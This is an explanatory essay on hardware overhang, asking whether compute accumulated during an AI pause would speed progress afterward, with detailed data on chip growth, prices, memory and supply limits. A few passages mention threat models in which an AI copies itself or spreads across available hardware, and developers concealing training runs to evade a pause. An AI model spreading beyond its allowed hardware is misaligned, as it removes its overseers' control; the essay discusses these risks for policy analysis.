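# Hardware growth and the speed of AI progress after a delay

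## The argument that a delay stores up faster progress

A pause in artificial intelligence (AI) development would stop developers from building more capable systems, but unless it also covered hardware, engineers could keep building better chips. Some people therefore expect computing power to accumulate during a pause and AI to advance unusually fast afterward. They call the unused computing power a compute overhang, or hardware overhang.

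*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written by Jeffrey Heninger in 2023 for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a thought experiment to show how this might happen. Suppose that a policy bans all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years, and that governments then lift the ban completely. Chip makers keep improving their products during the ban, so when it ends, developers can train systems with far more computing power than anyone could use before it. AI then advances very rapidly, perhaps even in a sudden jump, until it reaches the level it would have reached without a ban. Safety researchers would have less time with each generation of systems before the next one arrived, and the public would have less time to get used to any of them. Heninger described this worry in order to test it, and after searching the history of other technologies,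 he was doubtful.

### Terms

Compute is short for computing power. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. OpenAI's model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. The word also refers to capacity, the rate at which hardware performs these operations. A data center that sustained 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would need about 23 days for a training run the size of GPT-4's. Training produces a model, and running the finished model is called inference.

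Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Five years at that pace multiplies the number by 2^2.5, or roughly 5.7. Buyers care more about price-performance, the computing power, in FLOP per second, that a dollar of hardware buys. The total stock of AI chips can grow faster than price-performance, because factories can make more chips and customers can spend more on them.

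Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, so researchers use the term effective compute for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Hardware that is 5.7 times better and algorithms that are three times as efficient together give about 17 times the effective compute. How much difference this makes depends on how far apart the important levels of capability are. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates the distance from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Its best guess is that training AGI would take 10,000 times more effective compute than training the less capable AI. A 17-fold gain covers a little under a third of that distance on a logarithmic scale.

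A compute overhang exists when developers could quickly start using much more compute than they do. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), suggested measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. If a rule caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP and the leading developer could otherwise manage 10²⁷, the overhang is one order of magnitude. Catch-up growth is progress after a pause that is faster than it would have been at the same level of capability without the pause. For example, getting from one level of capability to another might take one year after a pause instead of the usual five.

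### The premises

The thought experiment gives its result only if all of the following are true:

1. Computing hardware keeps growing while the restriction lasts.
2. AI developers can use the growth.
3. More compute makes AI more capable.
4. The restriction ends fairly abruptly.
5. Nothing else limits the pace afterwards.

If hardware stalls along with AI, developers resume with roughly the chips they had, and a five-year ban delays AI by about five years. Heninger thought hardware would stall at least partly. AI is one of the major markets for graphics processors (GPUs) and the only market for tensor processors (TPUs), so a ban would remove some of the demand that pays for better chips. A partial stall would reduce the overhang but not eliminate it.

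Hardware can also improve in ways that don't immediately help AI developers much. Large training runs need many suitable chips, fast connections between them, and enough power to run them. If the better chips went into phones and game consoles during the ban, developers would have to build data centers before they could train anything very large. The extra compute would then arrive over the years of construction instead of all at once.

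The effect of a sudden increase in compute on capability is harder to determine. Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a system would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018. He also asked whether a leading lab could quickly carry out a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times GPT-4's training compute, without wasting most of it. He thought such a run would go better if the lab had completed one a tenth as large a year earlier, but he did not know how much better. If developers gain little from compute they have no practice using, a large overhang produces only modest growth in capability.

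How the restriction ends matters just as much. Stein-Perlman pointed out that if a restriction is stable and nobody can evade it, what developers could do without it makes no difference. Problems arise when a law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it out of alarm at a foreign rival. Developers might also get around the law by moving abroad or concealing their training runs. Concealment gets easier as hardware improves, because a run of any given size takes up a smaller share of the world's compute. A government that raised its limit on training runs in steps would let developers use up the same surplus gradually.

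Finally, developers need more than hardware. The August 2023 forum post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* lists algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including software for very large training runs and teams of very capable people working in one place. Many of these things have to happen in sequence, and more chips do not shorten the sequence. Stein-Perlman added that AI progress drives further progress: AI tools speed up research, revenue pays for larger training runs, and exciting results attract staff. A pause interrupts all of this. If these limits are strong enough, progress after a pause could be no faster than before, however much hardware has accumulated.

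How plausible these premises are depends on the policy. Under a cap on only the largest training runs, companies can still sell existing models, buy chips for them and look for better algorithms, so several of the premises are more plausible than under a ban on all progress.

### Three claims about what a pause does

People who raise overhang as an objection to a pause can mean different things. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that a pause would be harmful on balance from the weaker claim that it would help less than a naive estimate suggests. The post also lists two claims about campaigning for a pause, that it would bring bad publicity and that the effort would do more good elsewhere, but neither concerns the speed of AI progress. Much of the post's reasoning is about a separate question, how a pause changes the years in which progress is fast.

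The claim that a pause delays progress by less than its own length is the easiest to make precise. Stein-Perlman described two simplified models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, and a pause of length *t* delays every later capability by *t*. In the other, there is an underlying curve of what is possible at each date, and developers return to it as soon as they are allowed to, so the pause causes no lasting delay. He expected reality to fall somewhere between the two. If developers recover a share *c* of the lost progress, the lasting delay is (1 − *c*) × *t*, so a five-year pause with *c* at 0.6 causes a lasting delay of two years.

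A pause can still have some benefit even if progress fully catches up afterward. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* notes that a pause delays dangerous AI if AI would otherwise have reached the dangerous level before the pause ended. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have arrived in three years, a five-year pause that holds delays it by at least two years.

Any of these delays could also change which years see fast progress. In the forum post's example, AI can either gain one point of capability at each of ten steps, or gain nothing for nine steps and then all ten points at once. Both paths reach the same place at the same time. In a variant with a five-year pause, AI normally gains one level a year and the pause begins at level 0. Developers climb six levels in the year after the pause, which puts them back on the old path at level 6 in year 6. Levels 7 to 10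 still take a year each. Anyone who thinks level 4 is dangerous has reason to worry, because developers pass through it during the fast year. For someone who thinks the danger comes at level 10, the last levels before it take as long as they would have without the pause, and the only loss is experience with weaker systems.

Anyone who argues that a pause is harmful on balance has to show that the lost years were worth more than the time the pause provides. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* breaks this argument into two claims. The first is that most progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, will come from studying models that are close to superhuman. The second is that the rebound after a pause will be so fast that researchers will reach any given level of capability having learned less than they would have without the pause. Stein-Perlman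 gave some support to the underlying concern because he thought that time is more valuable near the end, when researchers have stronger models to work with and a clearer view of what powerful AI looks like.

The forum post accepts the point about alignment for the sake of argument but disputes the speed of the rebound. People who expect to learn mainly from advanced models also tend to expect the final stretch to be short, perhaps a couple of years, even if nobody pauses. They would lose much of that stretch to a pause only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The author considers this unlikely because a pause would slow investment in chips, research and infrastructure at the same time, and cites the chip shortage of the time as very strong evidence. The shortage seems to be weaker evidence than that. It did show how slowly manufacturers expand supply, but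 it also showed that developers were short of chips in particular, and a pause would give manufacturers time to deliver them.

### From *Superintelligence* to OpenAI

Early accounts of overhang concerned slow progress in software, not a deliberate halt. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) considered what would happen if computing power kept doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence proved extremely hard to find. Once someone found them, there could be huge amounts of cheap hardware to run them on. AI systems could copy themselves across it until they outnumbered people, and they might think thousands or millions of times faster. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term in the same way and contrasts it with the case where the software comes before cheap hardware, which makes the first powerful AI expensive and therefore rare.

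Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One chapter asks how quickly a machine of human-level intelligence would become superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary written for an online reading group, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be low for hardware, since a project might expand by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

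A later chapter asks whether faster hardware progress is good. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom expected it to bring machine intelligence sooner and to make crude methods workable, so that developers would need less understanding of what they built. It would also tend to enlarge the overhang and so speed up the intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement of AI. The one possible advantage he saw was a better chance that a single decision-making body would end up in charge of the world and prevent destructive competition. The disadvantages were less time to respond, the difficulty of limiting how much hardware an AI could reach, and the help that cheap compute would give to small and less careful projects. On balance, he judged more hardware to be bad. Bostrom returned to timing, and delay in particular, in a 2026 paper.

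In a comment on *Superintelligence 6*, one member of the reading group objected that if hardware is cheap and useful, a project on its way to human-level AI should already be using a great deal of it. This is a good objection to the idea that an overhang could arise by accident. It is weaker against an overhang caused by a pause, because the restriction explains why developers have left the hardware unused.

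Bostrom was thinking mainly of hardware for running AI, whereas the recent debate is mostly about hardware for training it. The same chips can often do both. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and that the model could run on about eight. If so, the hardware that trained GPT-4 could afterwards run more than a thousand copies of it.

In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the idea to argue for starting early. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* favors a gradual transition that gives people and institutions time to adapt. In a passage reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late, and whether the takeoff from the first AGI to much more powerful successors is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI considered an early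 AGI with a slow takeoff the safest combination. He thought an early start would make coordination easier and would probably lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang."

OpenAI made this argument about when AGI should arrive and did not mention a pause in it. OpenAI also wrote that slowing down at critical junctures would probably be important, and that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of training compute.

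Readers were not sure what Altman meant by overhang. One participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that if AGI came very soon, developers would not yet have bought all the compute they could afford, so the overhang would be large. Another took Altman to be comparing AGI today, which would need a massive and noticeable amount of hardware, with AGI after a ten-year delay, which might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The phrase "long timelines" was also ambiguous in this exchange. AGI may be ten years away because researchers need ten years of work, using each new generation of chips as it arrives, or because they stop for ten years and then finish almost at once. Hardware goes unused on a large scale only in the second case.

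Hadshar and Lintz applied the reasoning directly to pauses in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They thought it plausible that the overhang was small when they wrote compared with what it would be later, and argued that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase it. They valued time during takeoff more than time before it, so they were willing to have takeoff start sooner if it would then last longer.

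### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

In February 2024, news broke that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to pay for more AI chips (Mollman 2024, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are ‘playing a game of one-upmanship’*). The journalist Garrison Lovely objected at once, in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, that this contradicted what Altman had written a year before. If abundant compute makes takeoff faster and more dangerous, someone who fears an overhang should not want to add to the supply. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise close to the full sum, but thought the plan was inconsistent whatever the amount, because cheaper compute speeds up AI without necessarily improving anyone's understanding of it. In a later comment, he wrote that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

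Some readers defended the plan. In the LessWrong comments on Lovely's article, Logan Zoellner argued that more chips could still mean a slower takeoff. He reasoned that if companies invest heavily now and useful but limited AI spreads through the economy, the first AGI will arrive after others have already exploited many of the easy opportunities, so its advantage over everything around it will be smaller.

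Gerald Monroe, who works on hardware for AI, described a scenario in which investors ignore AI for twenty years while compute becomes 256 times cheaper. The $7 trillion project would then cost about $27 billion, and someone would eventually try it with hardware already installed around the world. If developers instead used every new chip as it left the factory, they would see what each increase in scale does before making the next. Monroe added that today's AI chips suit particular kinds of neural network and might be of little use to a very different system.

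Steven Byrnes replied with two thought experiments in the same comments. If all the technical, economic and intellectual progress of the next century happened overnight, there would be extremely powerful AGI tomorrow, which is about as fast as a takeoff can be. So not everything that brings AGI closer slows the takeoff. And if every human being hibernated for twenty years and then picked up where they had left off, the delay would not make the takeoff any faster. The effect of a delay depends on which input holds AI back, and whether that input grows while the others are paused. Many people, including Altman in 2023 as Byrnes read him, believed that the limited number of chips was a large part of what held AI back, which would make a rush to produce more chips the wrong policy. Zoellner conceded that he might have been carried away, but still thought that limiting training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP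 for a decade would make it easy for a rogue actor to leap ahead of everyone else.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about chip factories. Monroe's case for continuous use compares a world that builds and uses AI chips with one that neglects AI altogether, but the question was whether OpenAI should add to the chip supply in a world already building AI as fast as it could. For pauses, the hibernation example is evidence against any general rule that delay makes AI progress faster. A pause that also froze the supply of chips would be much more like hibernation than like Heninger's five-year ban.

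In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who warn that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, reject the idea of racing to avoid an overhang. Supporters of racing expect it to keep change gradual, because the smartest AI systems would always need a sizable share of the world's computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence probably has thresholds, and that an AI that needed much of the world's hardware might be capable enough to invent better algorithms and chips. A thousand faster systems could follow soon after. There is plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data center draws as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much power as a large light bulb. They also argue that if training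 takes the most compute, finishing it frees a lot of hardware to run copies of the new system, whether or not anyone has paused. And building AI sooner does nothing to solve alignment, which they think nobody is close to solving.

Yudkowsky and Soares call Altman's argument an excuse and say his later rush to build computing hardware showed it was hollow. That rush is evidence about Altman's motives but has no bearing on whether stored compute would speed up progress after a pause. Their other points also leave that possibility open. If a newly trained AI can spread to whatever hardware is available, it would have more hardware to spread to after a pause in which the supply of chips kept growing.

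## How fast AI hardware has been growing

The size of the overhang a pause could create depends partly on how fast hardware grows. Hardware grows through better chips, which come from research, and through more chips, which depend mainly on how much customers spend and how fast suppliers can expand.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing capacity that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

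Epoch AI usually counts capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. These speeds come from specification sheets, and real performance can fall well short of them.

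### Better chips

A transistor is a microscopic switch, and a chip with more of them can carry out more operations at once. In *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 article on the limits of hardware, Sarah Constantin found that Moore's law still held for the number of transistors on a chip. But Gordon Moore's original 1965 observation concerned only the number of transistors at the lowest price per transistor, and in that sense the law failed years ago. Constantin cites estimates from International Business Strategies that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and then rose, until transistors on the newest chips of 2023 cost about as much as they had in 2005.

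Smaller transistors once brought a second benefit, called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard of IBM. If a manufacturer shrinks a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor *k*, the transistor can switch *k* times as fast while using 1/*k*² as much power and 1/*k*² as much area, so power per unit of area stays the same. A chip of a given size could therefore hold more transistors, and run them faster, without getting hotter. This stopped working in the mid-2000s, because transistors leak too much current if the voltage falls much further. Constantin notes that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. Chips have improved since then mainly by doing more operations in parallel, and they use more power as a result. In Epoch AI's chip data, Nvidia's A100 is rated at 400 watts and its successor, the H100, at 700 watts. The H100 performs about 3.2 times as many 8-bit operations per second,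 or about 1.8 times as many per watt.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months, while power needs and hardware costs each doubled every year. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year, which implies that energy efficiency and performance per dollar each improved by about 26% a year.

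Some of the gain in speed comes from less precise arithmetic. A chip can usually process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit numbers, and each takes half the memory. AI models tolerate the loss of precision well. According to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a dataset of more than 180 AI chips, developers have moved to shorter formats as manufacturers have built chips that support them. Halving the number of bits doubles a chip's nominal speed without better transistors, but developers can do this only a few more times before they run out of bits. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman 2024), also from Epoch AI, reports growth in chip speed equivalent to about 35% a year.

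Chips also need data to work on, and memory has often been too slow to supply it. Constantin reported that over 20 years the peak bandwidth of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, had grown 30-fold (about 19% a year), while processors had become 90,000 times faster (about 77% a year). She calculated that if developers let the time spent moving data no more than double, memory would limit the growth of training compute to threefold by 2030. In that case, she thought, something like GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040.

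That calculation was out of date within about two years. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4. Developers had found ways to move less data, as Constantin had thought they might, and manufacturers had put much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked layers of DRAM, next to the processor. The newest figures reverse the old pattern. As of November 2026, capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The higher figure is based on a performance index that takes account of memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

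Epoch AI found that the price-performance of AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the total performance of all the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so that switching to shorter numbers wouldn't count as progress. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

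Three years is a short period for estimating a trend, especially one that moves in jumps, but a longer comparison gives the estimate some support. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, that is also about 49% a year. The rate of 26% from Pilz and colleagues is lower partly because they measured complete systems over a different period. Over the five years of Heninger's imaginary ban, the amount of compute a dollar buys would grow about 3.2 times at 26% a year and about 7.3 times at 49%.

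### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025. In 2026 a memory shortage and very strong demand for AI raised several prices, and whether compute still got cheaper depends on which price one uses.

Buyers often don't pay the advertised price. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price for renting an H100 was $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An index of transactions was 22% lower, at $2.74. Most AI chips have no official list price for outright purchase, so Epoch AI estimates what buyers pay. Its H100 estimates are $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

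Rents then rose. By May 2026 an hour on a GPU cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying up capacity. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reported that Nebius, which rents out AI chips, would raise its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from October. Price movements were mixed in late November, when EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the two Blackwell chips at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour, respectively. Customers who kept renting the same model of chip got less compute per dollar in 2026 than the year before.

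Manufacturing costs are much lower than market prices. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Buyers paid roughly $196 billion for AI chips in 2025, based on the sum of quarterly figures in Epoch AI's price data. The two totals do not cover exactly the same chips, but components seem to account for only about a quarter of the price. Much of the rest is profit for the designer. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use and avoid most of that markup. This is a large part of why Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in Epoch AI's data, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. An outside buyer would probably get less performance per dollar from the TPU.

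Memory's share of component costs grew from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, and memory prices then rose sharply. Global DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% in a year, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold.

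The increases have since become smaller. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported that TrendForce, another market research firm, expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. For 2027, TrendForce forecasts quarterly increases that start at 5% to 10% and fall to between zero and 5% by the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce also expects HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, 288 gigabytes, the amount on Nvidia's B300, would cost about $7,000 to $13,000. The top of that range is half of what a whole H100 cost in 2025.

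The DRAM shortage may continue despite smaller price increases. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported that manufacturers were restricting shipments and that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. If those sources are right, TrendForce's forecast of nearly flat prices by late 2027 looks optimistic.

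A dollar of investment probably still bought more compute in 2026 than in 2025, though the gain was smaller than before. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that major cloud companies' capital spending would grow 98% in 2026. If chip makers sold 2.5 times as much compute as in 2025, each dollar bought about 26% more. The comparison is rough because capital spending also pays for buildings and ordinary servers, and other companies buy AI chips too.

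TrendForce's forecast is much worse for 2027, with spending rising another 50% and memory's share of it rising from 47% to 68%. If the cloud companies spent 100 units in 2025, they would spend 198 in 2026, with 93 going to memory and 105 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend 297, with 202 going to memory and 95 to everything else. All of the growth in spending would go to memory, largely to pay higher prices for it. The price of compute could then fall slowly or not at all, even if chip designs kept improving.

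### More chips

According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips in total by the end of 2025. That total had tripled during the year. About 16 million H100e were in operation if cloud companies take three months to install a chip, and about 12 million if they take six.

At such rates, most of the world's AI hardware is always new. If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, chips from the latest year make up 60% of all chips ever sold, and chips from the latest two years make up 84%. The total therefore hardly changes when old chips wear out. If sales levelled off, the total would keep growing for some time, because each year's sales would still add a large amount.

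No single developer controls most of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates of the compute that the five leading AI developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100e) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
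| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the chips in operation if the total was 16 million. Smaller AI companies, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and models for images, biology and robotics probably used much of the rest.

Leading developers have been able to grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's power capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its chips also improved, and Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew about 17-fold over those two years, or roughly fourfold a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and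 over 80% after five. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply. In late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending was still growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and threefold at OpenAI.

Most of the growth in the world's supply has come from spending. Epoch AI's quarterly price data add up to about $39 billion of AI chip purchases in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. Multiplying the growth in spending by the improvement in price-performance gives the growth in compute sold:

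| Period | Spending | Compute per dollar | Compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.1 | × 1.23 | × 3.8 |
| 2024 to 2025 | × 1.6 | × 1.91 | × 3.1 |
| Both years | × 5.0 | × 2.35 | × 11.8 |

On a logarithmic scale, which we use because the factors multiply, spending accounts for about 85% of the growth in 2024 and two thirds of the growth over 2024 and 2025 combined. In 2025, better chips contributed more than spending because Blackwell arrived. But by Epoch AI's other measure, in H100e, sales grew only 2.7-fold that year, which would make the two contributions about equal. If TrendForce's figure for 2026 is right, spending again accounts for most of the growth that year.

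### What limits the supply

An AI chip needs three scarce components: a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, which usually comes from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC; high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron; and advanced packaging, which connects the memory to the logic closely enough for data to move quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American chip designers used over 90% of both the world's HBM and TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies.

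Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC responded by expanding its packaging capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to remain one through 2027. All three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

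Logic has been easier to obtain because AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and computers for existing capacity. AI companies use only 12% of the supply, so they could in principle expand about eightfold before using it all. This room to expand will shrink as Nvidia moves to TSMC's 3-nanometer process and orders grow. Once AI companies use most of the world's advanced logic, they can expand only as fast as manufacturers build factories.

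Electricity is also a growing constraint. The Colossus supercomputer at Elon Musk's xAI, the largest in the world in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. It later became the largest, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had overtaken it by November 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the record for compute in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Worldwide, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts by July 2026, roughly as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

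Money may become scarce too. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Five of the biggest spenders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on course, from the third quarter of 2026, to invest more than their operations bring in. For the world's compute to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

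Construction takes time even when the money is available. In an essay on how lead times could slow AI, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait at each scale of investment:

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
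| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. The essay argues that longer lead times slow growth, because investors will not risk a thousandfold expansion at once. They will expand in steps and wait to see what each one earns. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030. Including this effect moves the date to about 2035.

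So far, developers have not slowed down in this way. In the essay, OpenAI's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, but the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Developers can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed Colossus in 122 days. But a data center is easier to build than a chip factory, since it uses chips that have already been made. Nobody has shown that they can build an advanced chip factory nearly as quickly.

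### Training compute as a product

The compute that goes into one training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = performance per unit of chip area × total chip area × share of the chips in the run × length of the run

An H100 has about 814 square millimeters of silicon and can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 1.2 × 10¹² per square millimeter. At that density, the 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 correspond to about 13,000 square meters of chips, a little less than two soccer fields. Their combined peak speed was 1.6 × 10²² FLOP per second. Training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data, and Epoch AI assumes 30% of peak in a similar example. At that rate, all of them working on a single run for 100 days would have performed about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

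Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is just over 1% of that. Under the same assumptions, such a run needs about 190,000 H100s. Stein-Perlman's hypothetical run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take a little over seven months using all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have had to stop serving customers and running experiments, and the chips were spread over many sites.

The same formula works for growth. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, performance per unit of area grows by a factor of 1.35 a year and chip production by 1.65, so together they increase computing power by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If the share of the world's chips used in the largest run also grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, the compute used in that run grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, as long as the run's length stays the same.

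Actual growth has been faster. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six, and that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Dividing the first rate by the second leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else, mainly longer runs and the larger share of chips used in each run. The forecast also assumed 1.5 for this factor, so it was too low because it underestimated chip production. If chip performance grew 1.35-fold a year, as Rahman's figure also suggests, the quantity of chips grew about 2.4-fold, well above the forecast's 1.65.

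Sales of compute are now growing 2.5-fold a year, so the same factor of 1.5 implies that the compute used in the largest runs grows about 3.8-fold a year. Two of the four quantities have limits, however. A run cannot use more than all the chips, and developers would run into practical obstacles long before that, because they also need chips for inference and a run works best when its chips are close together. Runs already last months, and Constantin doubted that companies would find it profitable to spend years training one model. Eventually, training compute can grow only as fast as chip production and performance allow.

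### How long Moore's law can last

The first argument that hardware growth will end early is about heat. The smaller a transistor is, the less energy it takes to switch. Once that energy is close to the energy of random molecular motion, the transistor will turn on and off by itself. Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that this happens in silicon when the transistor's gate, the part that controls the current, is 4 to 5 nanometers long. She expected manufacturers to reach that size by 2030.

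Manufacturers would also have to print such small features. They print chips by shining ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, but light cannot resolve details much smaller than about half its wavelength. X-rays have shorter wavelengths, but they knock electrons loose in everything they hit, which blurs the pattern. In 2023 the smallest features anyone had made with X-rays were 30 nanometers wide, larger than what the best ultraviolet machines could print. Paolo Gargini, chair of the semiconductor industry's international roadmap, expected ultraviolet printing to reach its limits around 2029.

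Some people think power is already the tighter limit. A chip with twice as many transistors, each using as much power as before, needs twice as much electricity and gives off twice as much heat. If the cooling system can't remove that heat, part of the chip has to stay switched off. Much of the energy goes into moving data along wires, and smaller transistors do little to reduce that energy.

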